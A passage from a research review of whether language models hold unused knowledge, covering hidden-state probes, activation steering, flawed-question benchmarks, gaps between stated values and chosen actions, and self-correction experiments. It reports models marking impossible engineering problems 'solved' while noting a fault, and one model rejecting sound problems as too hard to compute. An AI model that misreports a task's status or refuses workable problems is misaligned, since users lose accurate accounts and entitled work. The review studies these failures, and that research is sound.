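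One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The scores come from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
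| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, which Gekhman and colleagues count as perfect knowledge. Yet it gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right and "Volvo" only 8%. If a 50% cut-off were applied to each answer separately, the probe would classify all six as wrong.

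"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with candidate answers drawn from 1,000 samples per question. It measured K, the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scored higher. A probe of the models' hidden states had a higher K than the best score based on their outputs, by a relative 40% on average, 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best output score was always P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. Asking the model to judge answers therefore recovered some of the knowledge that its generation probabilities missed.

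On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave that answer a generation probability below 1%. Some of these results could be due to luck, since with ten wrong candidates a random ranking would put the added answer first on one in eleven of these questions, or about 5% of all questions, and less often with longer lists.

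The hidden knowledge was modest in absolute terms. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. Even when every list included a correct answer, the probe's highest-scored answer was wrong on 68% of the questions, so in most cases the probe provided no evidence that the model knew the answer.

### Verdicts on the wrong side of a threshold

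Some information that seems hidden inside a model can be read from its output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, while a probe of its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

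But the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" also separated valid from invalid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89. The difference was larger for valid conclusions but never fell below zero, so the model always answered "YES", a very pure case of endorsement bias. Moving the threshold raised accuracy to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting the scores towards the threshold, much as examples had mainly improved calibration in 2022. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the score difference shrank to about 0.01.

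Villuri and colleagues conclude that output probabilities already contain most of what others have called hidden knowledge. This holds for their logic task, but a shifted threshold can't explain the results on spouses and record labels, because K depends only on how the answers are ranked, and a constant lean towards "True" doesn't change the ranking.

### Changing the activations

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, altered a model's activations and observed its output. They first trained a probe on each attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their main setting, and added a fixed vector to each selected head's output at every token. The vector pointed from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.

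The experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". The vector raised the score of Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. In a comparison on the underlying LLaMA model, the vector raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a random direction raised it to only 31.2% and the direction of the probe's weights to 34.8%. The direction that best separated true from false therefore wasn't the best one for changing the output.

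These results show more than a correlation, because changing activations along a particular direction changed what the model wrote. They are weaker evidence that the model already had the right answers but did not use them. When Li, Patel and colleagues compared the probabilities of listed answers, Alpaca's accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. If the vector had helped the model use knowledge of which answer was right, we would expect a larger gain in this comparison. The vector may mostly have made the model less likely to repeat popular beliefs, and stronger interventions produced more replies of "I have no comment". Putting worked examples in LLaMA's prompt also raised the main score to 49.5%, more than the 43.5% that the intervention achieved with a similar amount of data.

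Later experiments give mixed results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a model's TruthfulQA scores differed by 9.1 percentage points between pushing it towards a learned correctness direction and pushing it away. Two control directions produced almost no difference. However, the paper scored answers by counting shared keywords, and the 9.1 points compare two altered models, so they don't show an improvement over the original. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that never answered truthfully in trials with a rival, although a probe could read the truth from its activations perfectly. Small pushes along the probe's direction had no consistent effect, but larger pushes might have one.

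In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough search for a usable direction, in a model with only 3 million parameters. They trained it to combine six numbers into a target and to write a marker when it goes back to an earlier step. For example, it has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. If it starts with 6 × 75 = 450, it can't reach the target without going back, but if it starts with 10 × 50 = 500, it only has to subtract 75. Early on, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be right, and by the end their AUC was about 0.94.

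The researchers then pushed the activations along directions found in three ways. One direction was a vector optimized to make right answers more likely. In a typical comparison on 256 puzzles, pushing along it corrected five wrong answers and spoiled three right ones. Pushing along the probes' directions in all 22 attention heads corrected three and spoiled seven. The pushes changed how long the model's solutions were and how often it backtracked, so they were strong enough to affect its behavior.

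Still, a model could use an internal signal of being on the right track even if adding a fixed vector to change that signal doesn't improve its answers. If the model used the signal to decide when to go back, strengthening it would make the model persist with hopeless attempts, and weakening it would make the model abandon good ones. A fixed vector also contains no information about which two numbers to combine next. The failure to improve answers shows that researchers can't make the model more accurate just by strengthening the signal, at least in this small model, but it doesn't show that the model makes no use of it.

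*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that different interventions can produce the same behaviour, so a steering vector that produces a behaviour may not recreate a state that the model enters by itself.

### What a probe may be detecting

A probe learns from labelled examples, so critics object that it may learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the model's solution. Linear probes have little capacity to do this, and Villuri and colleagues reduced the risk further by testing on logical structures absent from the probe's training. They also found little signal in the model's first layers, and a separate text encoder reached only 0.64 on the same task. The probe must therefore have relied on something the model had computed.

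A probe may also pick up visible features of the answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose a right answer from four samples in 34 of 39 cases, while a selector that used only features such as the answer's length and completeness did so in 35. When Villuri and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model write its own conclusions, ten visible features predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.95, against 0.82 for the probe, because the model often failed by writing fragments. Gekhman's short factual answers leave less room for this, but every study of free generation needs to compare its probe with a predictor that uses only visible features.

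Probes often fail on new kinds of question. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset rarely outperformed the model's own token scores on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early-layer probes trained on plain statements swapped the labels "true" and "false" when statements contained "not". This problem disappeared in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by contrast, found that probes trained on simple statements transferred well to question answering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries to reconcile these findings by proposing that models have some truth directions that apply to every subject and others that apply to only one. If so, a probe that fails to transfer may still have detected truth within one subject, and a probe that works on trivia may not detect truth in general.

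The signal may also track how familiar or plausible an answer is. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not truthfulness. Villuri and colleagues measured this for logic by removing the premises, which are needed to judge whether a conclusion follows. The probe's AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82, so plausibility explained much of its success. When the wrong conclusions used the same words as the correct ones but swapped who did what to whom, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.59, so some of the signal does depend on the reasoning.

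### Whether the information arrives in time

Gekhman's probe works only after the model has read a candidate answer, so it can't show that the model fails to use a judgment during generation. If "Volvo Buses" never came up in 1,000 samples, the model had no opportunity to recognize it while generating. Such cases suggest that recall and recognition are separate competences, or that the model, like Tulving and Thomson's participants, needs the right cue.

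Orgad's signal is strongest at the answer's tokens, when the model has already begun to write the answer. At the end of the question, before the model has written any of the answer, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.82. The signal at that point is early enough to influence the answer, but it may only indicate that the question is hard. A model could use it to decline to answer, but not to find the right answer.

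The number puzzles come closest to showing a judgment that is available early enough to use, because the signal appears while the model can still change its answer. A larger model that writes a first attempt, reads it and then continues reasoning would also have that chance. Neither case yet shows that the model has a correct judgment and fails to act on it.

To show that, researchers would need cases where the model answers wrongly even though a probe scored the right answer above its rivals beforehand. They would then have to strengthen only that preference and see whether the model switches to the right answer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable control, which checks whether an intervention raises the probability of the correct answer's tokens more than the probability of random tokens. Researchers would also need to try removing the preference.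 If that never changes an answer, even a correct one, the model doesn't use what the probe detects.

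## Tests in which the model is not asked to judge

Researchers can also look for an unused judgment without examining hidden states. They give a model a task that it would handle differently if it applied the judgment, but don't mention the judgment in the request. Then they ask for the judgment in a separate prompt. Flawed questions suit this design because a model that detects the flaw should point it out.

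### Science questions that can't be answered as written

For *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected faulty questions from about 100 undergraduate and graduate students. They asked for natural errors, such as false premises, contradictory conditions and missing information, and removed questions that weren't scientific or had obvious faults. Two annotators then independently judged whether each remaining question looked meaningful but had no valid answer. Both said yes for 2,610 questions, only one for 13,198, and neither for 2,183. The test set is 1,000 of the questions both accepted, 125 from each of eight subjects.

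The two annotators agreed on only 27% of the questions. About half of their individual judgments were "yes", so random answers would have matched about half the time. Perhaps one annotator was much stricter than the other, or they disagreed about which faults were too trivial to count. Either way, the low agreement casts some doubt on the questions that both accepted.

Ahn and colleagues gave each test question to four models, using three different prompts. The first only asked for an answer. The second also asked the model to identify any issues in the question that prevented an answer. The third asked the model to say, "Yes or No", whether the question had an issue that prevented a valid answer, and to explain why. The table shows how often the models recognized an issue.

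| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with the hint | Asked whether there is an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and none was built to reason at length before answering, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

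One of the questions describes a classifier tested on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Its accuracy is 95%, its precision (the share of its positive calls that are right) is 90%, and its recall (the share of positive cases it finds) is 85%. The question asks for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With 100 cases of each kind, a recall of 85% means 15 missed positives, so accuracy can't exceed 185/200, or 92.5%. The precision implies about nine false alarms as well, which lowers accuracy to about 88%. The three figures are therefore inconsistent, and GPT-4 recognized this when asked. When told just to answer, it calculated

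F1 = 2 × 0.90 × 0.85 / (0.90 + 0.85) = 0.874

But the formula doesn't use accuracy. A user who had mistyped the accuracy would want exactly this number, preferably with a warning.

In another question, a combined set of card decks contains 543 clubs, Jake holds 561 of them, and he returns 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93. When asked about the question, it correctly objected that Jake held more clubs than there were, but it also objected that a standard deck has only 13 clubs, which is irrelevant when there are many decks. In a third question, geologists look for oil in folded rocks called "synclines", although oil usually collects in the opposite kind of fold. GPT-4 flagged this question too, but for its grammar, and missed the geological error. A "Yes" therefore doesn't always mean that a model found the fault.

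### Sound questions and the training remedy

The test set contains no sound questions, so a model that always replied "Yes" would score 100% on the third prompt. Asking whether a question has an issue may also make a model more likely to say "Yes". If Qwen also said "Yes" to 90% of sound questions, its 95% score would be little evidence that it can tell flawed questions from sound ones.

Other studies also include valid questions as a control. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's device. The model declined to answer 30.9% of 110 questions with false premises but only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones, so nearly all of its few refusals were to questions with false premises. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models criticize faulty questions about images, compared seven models on 639 pairs of valid and faulty questions. Models that caught more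 of the faulty questions could also wrongly criticize more of the valid ones.

Ahn and colleagues blame the failure on token-by-token generation, which they think mixes the choice between checking and answering with the writing of the answer. Their experiment doesn't test this hypothesis. Token-by-token generation can't be a sufficient cause, because the models also produce their verdicts this way and usually report a fault when they do. The prompts also set different tasks, and only the third asks the model solely to find faults.

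As a remedy, Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B to begin each reply with a marker for either diagnosing or answering. They trained it on both an ordinary answer and a diagnosis for each training question. When Qwen itself generated both (self-distillation), its unprompted recognition of faults rose from 10.8% to 67.8%. When a GPT model generated them, recognition reached only 42.7%. After self-distillation, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell only slightly, from 34.2% to 33.9%.

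This is a large improvement on faulty questions, but the training doesn't obviously teach a model to tell faulty questions from sound ones. Every training question was one that at least one annotator had called faulty, and each came with both an answer and a diagnosis. Ahn and colleagues gave answers 0.6 times the weight of diagnoses. Under their formula, a model does best on the training questions by choosing diagnosis with a probability of 1/(1 + 0.6), or about 63%, regardless of the question's content.

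The closest result to a false-alarm test comes from the version trained on GPT outputs. It chose the diagnosis marker for 54% of faulty questions, 32% of ordinary questions about causation and 20% of GPQA questions. It often chose the marker without then giving a diagnosis, and only 13% of its replies about causation and none on GPQA were diagnoses. These figures suggest some ability to tell faulty questions from ordinary ones, but the model could have been responding to the format, because the ordinary questions were multiple-choice and about 90% of the faulty ones were open-ended.

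Some of the remaining failures are debatable. One question asks how many swimming pools a giraffe's drinking water would fill over ten years. The trained model stated an assumption of 200,000 litres per pool and answered about 0.91, which many people would prefer to an objection. In another question, an atom's first two electron levels are full, and the options for its number of electrons are 2, 4 and 6. Ahn and colleagues are right that none of the options is correct, but they give the answer as 8, and it should be 10 (2 + 8).

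### Impossible engineering problems

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. The two problems in each pair differ in one number or assumption, which makes one of them physically impossible. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million. The prompt didn't warn that a problem might be faulty, but each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

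GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3. Skill at mechanics doesn't fully explain the differences. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems, though it solved only 16 of 25 separate sound problems and Opus 4.8 solved 19. The models rarely rejected sound problems, except for gpt-oss-120b, which rejected more sound problems than impossible ones because it judged the calculations too difficult to do by hand.

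In one impossible problem, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads must lift its left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem states that a gauge shows this end 2.84 mm lower. The models handled the contradiction in four ways:

- GPT-6 Astra said that the gauge contradicted the mechanics, and reported "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 said that the gauge reading was inconsistent, ignored it, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved".
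- Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the reading without questioning it.

Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the fault, and 11 solved a corrected version. AI raters classified these replies and no human expert checked them, although numerical checks confirmed the corrected solutions. A program that read only the status would miss the warning that an engineer would see in the replies. Ahn and colleagues' criterion for success also excludes replies that identify a fault and then answer a corrected question, so such replies may account for part of the gap they found.

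Yang and Wang later replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the models for the type of defect and a reason, but didn't tell them to check for faults. For Sonnet 5, the table covers only the 16 pairs with results under both formats.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, "cannot solve" offered | Impossible problems rejected, "flawed" offered | Sound problems solved, "cannot solve" offered | Sound problems solved, "flawed" offered |
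|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

A small change to the reply format could therefore nearly eliminate the failure, though three models then solved fewer sound problems. The rates are also unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later run with the same prompt. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or its results simply vary that much.

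### What models say and what they choose

Other tests ask a model for an opinion and then give it a situation in which that opinion should matter. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,225 such pairs for *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*. For example, a model says whether children should learn to compete or cooperate, then plays a summer camp counselor who must choose between an individual obstacle race and a team challenge.

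Across 12 models, the two choices matched between 49% and 76% of the time, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring highest. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4 Turbo's chance-corrected agreement was 0.52. But someone who favours cooperation can organize a race without contradiction, and the models only chose between written descriptions of actions. The pairs also include economics questions, where a mismatch may be a mistake in applying a definition.

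Xu and colleagues suggest that models without assistant training often contradict themselves because they lack strong beliefs. If a model gives an option a probability of 52% in one question and 48% in the other, its choice changes even though the probabilities are nearly the same. They also conclude that assistant training makes the inconsistency worse, because the two sets of probabilities become less similar. But near-even probabilities are always similar, so this measure penalizes a model for becoming more decisive. The share of matching choices rose in three of the five models they tested before and after assistant training.

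In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models how much they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 combinations of country and topic. The models then chose between two actions written to express agreement or disagreement with the value. The stated value and the chosen action conflicted in only 14% to 19% of cases, although the paper's main results, F1 scores for "disagree" responses, are low, averaging 0.18 for GPT-3.5 and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini.

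That range is also misleading, because the models agreed with most values, and a model that always agreed would look perfectly consistent. The published figures imply a chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.14 for GPT-3.5 and 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the conflicts also depend on how the actions were worded. For example, one model endorsed loyalty but chose to publicly criticize members of its religious group when it disagreed with them. The wording contrasts public criticism with supporting the members "in every instance", which is more than loyalty requires.

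In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues had a model write down the basis for its decision just before acting. In their game, each button pays a random amount around an unknown average, and the player has 50 presses. Under a standard strategy, the player tries every button once, then presses whichever has the highest score, which is the button's average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often it has been pressed. If the player has pressed green, red and blue once each and received 1.41, 0.45 and −1.91, this strategy calls for an untested button, yellow or orange, whereas a greedy player would press green again.

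The prompt told Gemma 2 27B to calculate these scores and act on them. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. Even when they did, the model pressed the best button it had already tried in 58% of cases (the paper's introduction says 64%) and the recommended one in 21%. Under the researchers' definitions, those two choices can differ only while some button is untried, so the main failure was that the model explored too little. In a separate test where it had to try every button first, it came close to the standard strategy.

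### Was there a judgment to use?

In the game, Gemma's own reply contained the calculation, but its action didn't follow the conclusion. In the other tests, the evidence usually comes from a separate prompt, and a mismatch has at least three possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the model never formed the judgment while answering, although it could have if something had prompted it to check. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives a possible example. A model had to work out a total in dollars from a text that gave no prices. When the question mentioned only that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it lacked the financial information. When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it multiplied 14 by $3 without comment. It apparently checked whether it had enough numbers, but not whether the text supported them. However, a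 reader could also take "given that" as an instruction to assume the price, which would make $42 a reasonable answer.

A second possibility is that the model detected the fault but answered anyway to be helpful. The three recent Claude models clearly detected the faults in the problems they failed to reject, and they may have solved corrected versions because that seemed more useful. Ahn and colleagues read 646 cases in which GPT-4 flagged a faulty question only when asked to judge it, and they attribute about 12% to a preference for helpfulness. In about 35%, GPT-4 did arithmetic without checking the premise, and in about 25% it answered only the sound part of the question. But we can't tell from an ordinary reply that doesn't mention the fault whether the model had detected it.

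The hint gave the models permission to object but did not indicate that anything was wrong, so its effect is a rough measure of how much permission matters. It closed only 14% to 35% of the gap between their unprompted and prompted results. Even that may overstate the effect of permission, since the hint could also have made the models check for problems.

Finally, a model may find an issue in almost any question because it is later asked to look for one, as when GPT-4 criticized the grammar and missed the geological error.

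The following controls help to separate these explanations.

| Control | Judgment never formed | Judgment outweighed | Verdict created by the later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question about a sound twin | Few false alarms | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
| Ask for the exact fault and check it | Usually correct | Usually correct | Often a different complaint |
| Look for the fault in the ordinary reply | Absent | Sometimes stated | Absent |
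| Permit an objection without prompting a check | Little change | More objections to faulty questions | Little change |
| Probe the hidden state before the answer | No sign of the specific fault | A sign of the specific fault | No sign of the specific fault |

Reading a model's reasoning helps with the third control, but the evidence is often ambiguous. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that reasoning models left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged when the questions presupposed them most strongly. In a sample of 240 replies that supported false claims, 57% included doubt in the reasoning. Doubt is weaker than a judgment that the claim is false, and the models often then made small errors while assembling evidence for the claim.

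Allowing models to report a fault is also hard to separate from prompting them to look for one. Opus 4.8 hadn't mentioned the fault in most of its original failures, yet it rejected every impossible problem once "flawed" was an option. Yang and Wang acknowledge that the new format may have led models to check for faults as well as report them. A cleaner test would offer "solved", "solved after correcting the problem" and "flawed" in every condition, ask the model to explain its choice, and vary only whether the prompt included an instruction to look for faults.

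## Experiments on self-correction without outside feedback

The simplest way to make a model revise its own work is to show it its answer, ask it to find any problems, and then ask for a new answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no new information, tool result or outside verdict. They also ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one the first time.

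### The arithmetic of revising

To improve an answer by revising it, a model has to detect that the answer is wrong, find the mistake and fix it. It also has to leave correct answers unchanged, which matters more for more accurate models because they have more correct answers that revision could make wrong.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right. On a second look it repairs 20% of the wrong answers, which is 6, and spoils 10% of the right ones, which is 7. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 69%, although it repairs errors at twice the rate at which it spoils right answers. In general, if a is the first accuracy, r the share of wrong answers repaired and s the share of right answers spoiled, then

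new accuracy = a + (1 − a) × r − a × s

Revising raises accuracy only when the model's first accuracy, a, is below r/(r + s), where r is the share of wrong answers it corrects and s is the share of right answers it makes wrong. That threshold is 67% here, so a model with the same r and s but a first accuracy of 60% would improve to 62%.

A model can have a low repair rate because it notices few of its errors or because it fixes few of the ones it notices. If it notices half its errors and fixes 40% of those, it fixes 20% overall. It would also fix 20% if it noticed a quarter of its errors and fixed 80% of those. Final accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases.

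### Gains that depended on the true answers

Several papers in 2023 reported that models improved a lot by revising their answers. Huang and colleagues reran some of these experiments and found that the original setups had used the correct answer to determine when the model stopped revising. They then withheld the correct answer, so the model had to decide whether to change its own. The figures are percentages of correct answers after up to two rounds of revision.

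| | First answer | Revised, stopping at the true answer | Revised without the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA (trivia in several steps) | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

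Because the process stops at the correct answer, the model can't replace it with a wrong one, and each wrong answer gets up to two more tries. The common-sense questions have five options each. After a wrong first choice, trying two of the other four at random would find the right one half the time, which would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. Most of its gain on these questions therefore didn't require any understanding of what had gone wrong.

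GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each of the first two sets and 100 from HotpotQA, so a fall of two points is weak evidence. Llama 2's fall from 62.0% to 36.5% in school mathematics is far too large to be due to chance.

Some of the loss in accuracy came from the wording of the prompts. One prompt given to GPT-3.5, "find problems with your answer", implies that there are some. GPT-3.5 had correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. After that prompt, it reported a mistake in the calculation. A more neutral request to verify the answer lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in school mathematics by only one question in 200. But none of the three wordings that Huang and colleagues tried on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 raised accuracy.

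A first prompt that leaves a requirement unclear can also make revision look useful. In one earlier test, a model had to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the request to revise made this clear. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and revising lowered this to 75.1%.

### Finding a mistake and repairing it

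In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) set out to learn which part of self-correction fails. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them, and marked the first wrong step in each. In one solution, the model drops the word "hypochlorite" halfway through sorting four words.

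GPT-4 was the best at finding the first wrong step or recognizing that there was none, but it succeeded only 52.9% of the time. PaLM 2 succeeded on at most 24.7% of its own solutions. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly, so the tasks weren't ambiguous. Asking about each step separately made the models find more of the mistakes, but also made them report mistakes more often in solutions that had none.

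Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. The model wrote a different version of the wrong step and continued from there. It repaired between 18% and 44% of wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it was given a random location. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck in self-correction.

The method tests only a narrow kind of repair, because PaLM 2 didn't have to explain or even consider what was wrong. The software sampled up to eight replacements for a step, stopping when one differed from the original. Some repairs therefore came from just trying again, as the results for random locations confirm. Even with the true location, the method could spoil right answers, because some solutions reached the right answer despite a mistake. For swapped objects, it repaired 44% of wrong answers and spoiled 7% of right ones.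 These rates would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%.

Models have continued to have difficulty finding mistakes in some later tests. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate errors in students' solutions even when given a correct solution to compare against.

### When GPT-4 rejected its right answers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on problems whose solutions are easy to check. It had to combine four numbers to make 24 (Game of 24), give connected points different colours (graph colouring), and plan how to rearrange blocks (Blocksworld). Mystery Blocksworld is the same as Blocksworld but with the names disguised. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate prompt, and tried again with its own criticism included in the prompt,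 until it accepted a solution or had made 15 attempts. The last two columns come from separate tests of GPT-4's judgments.

| | First answer right | Right after self-criticism | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 21% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 96% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 15% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 97% | 1% |

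There were 100 problems of each kind, so the small falls in the first and last rows could be chance. The fall in graph colouring is much less likely to be. GPT-4's verdicts there were right 72% of the time, while rejecting every solution would have scored 76%. GPT-4 wrongly rejected correct solutions, which is the reverse of endorsement bias. This does more harm in a loop like this one, because the model discards its right answers and keeps going.

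Blocksworld is an exception to the usual summary of these experiments. GPT-4 was reasonably accurate there at recognizing both correct and incorrect solutions, and self-criticism raised its problem-solving accuracy by 15 points.

Stechly and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct expressions even after evaluating them correctly. Of the expressions that equalled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% but labelled only 79.1% correct.

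Accuracy rose in all four tasks when a program did the checking, but this isn't intrinsic self-correction, because a reliable checker gives the model information it lacked. Stechly and colleagues say that the amount of detail in the program's feedback made very little difference. But in their Blocksworld results, accuracy was 60% when GPT-4 learned only that a plan was wrong and 87% when it learned the first error. This supports Tyen's view that models can use the location of a mistake.

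Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed work published up to May 2024. They found no major study in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction in general tasks under fair conditions, meaning that the first prompt was as good as possible and the model had no access to the true answers. They attribute the failures to unreliable feedback, because models could usually revise well when the feedback was reliable. They allow for exceptions where checking is much easier than answering, such as a list of politicians born in New York, which can be checked one name at a time.

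Kamoi and colleagues also count the Game of 24 as a suitable task, because it's easy to check whether an expression makes 24. GPT-4's results suggest that an easy check isn't enough. The model has to check well and have a fair chance of finding a better answer afterwards.

### What a second look can add

If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, rereading its answer gives it no new evidence to correct the mistake. A longer review may only produce more arguments for the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues also argue that if the first prompt was good, the first answer should already be the best the model can give, so asking it to find problems can only pull it away from that answer.

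That argument assumes that the model used all the information it had, which is often false. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 made far fewer errors when it reasoned before answering, so reviewing an answer can help just by allowing more computation. It can also help when the mistake was a slip and the question contains everything needed to fix it. In one of Huang's examples, a hostess needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the 16 guests won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75, which counted them twice. On review, it corrected the cost of the bags from $18 to $24.

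Changing the form of a problem can make it easier. In an example from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a model has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first calculated 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, which left 4 × 6 = 24 and the right answer, 3. The second calculation didn't depend on the step that had failed. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) applies this idea more generally by having a model restate the task in abstract form before it corrects its answer, and reports that this improves intrinsic self-correction in large models.

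### Training a model to revise

Kumar and colleagues trained Google's Gemini models to make two attempts at each problem. Ordinary training on examples of corrected mistakes worked badly. The models mostly learned to leave their answers unchanged, or to correct the kinds of mistakes the original model had made but not the ones they now made.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own attempts reach the right answer, had a similar problem. A model can earn the full reward by giving the best possible first answer and never changing it. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages. They first rewarded only the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. They then rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. Training used the true answers, but in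 the tests the model had to decide without feedback whether to change its first answer.

The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, which give repairs and spoiled answers as shares of all problems.

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Mathematics, after training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |
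| Programming, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17% | 9% |
| Programming, after training | 52.4% | 64.6% | 32% | 6% |

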